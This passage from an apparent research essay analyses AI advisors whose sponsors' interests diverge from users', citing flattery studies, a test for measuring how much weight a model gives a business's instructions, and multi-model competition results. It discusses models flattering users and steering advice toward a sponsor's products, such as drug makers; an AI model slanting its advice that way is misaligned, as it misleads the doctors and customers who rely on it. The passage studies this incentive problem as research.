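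The preferences of opposed businesses could cancel out in training, as those of opposed users do. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* describes hypothetical medical models sponsored by drug companies that each want doctors to prescribe their own products. Since every drug has one maker, these preferences cancel out across the industry. A single model trained on feedback from all the companies might favour none of them, but instructions from each company about whose drugs to recommend would soon end that neutrality, as memory does with users.

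Jain and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied flattery in models that had a user to please but no business to serve, so their results don't show how much weight real models give to a business. A tester could estimate that weight, β, by asking the same customer's question under instructions from two rival businesses, one that wants an action 0.5 too high and one that wants an action 0.5 too low. If the model expects the customer to follow its advice, the gap between the two actions it recommends equals β.

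### Many advisors and one user

A user can also consult several models. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, note that when several senders advise on a question with more than one dimension, full revelation is generally possible in theory. In their experiments, this happened only in particular settings, and partial information was the norm. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* proves that a user can do nearly as well with several misaligned models as with one perfectly aligned one under certain conditions, including that some weighted combination of the models' payoffs comes close to the user's own. But the proof assumes that providers commit in advance to how their models will converse, which senders in cheap talk can't do.
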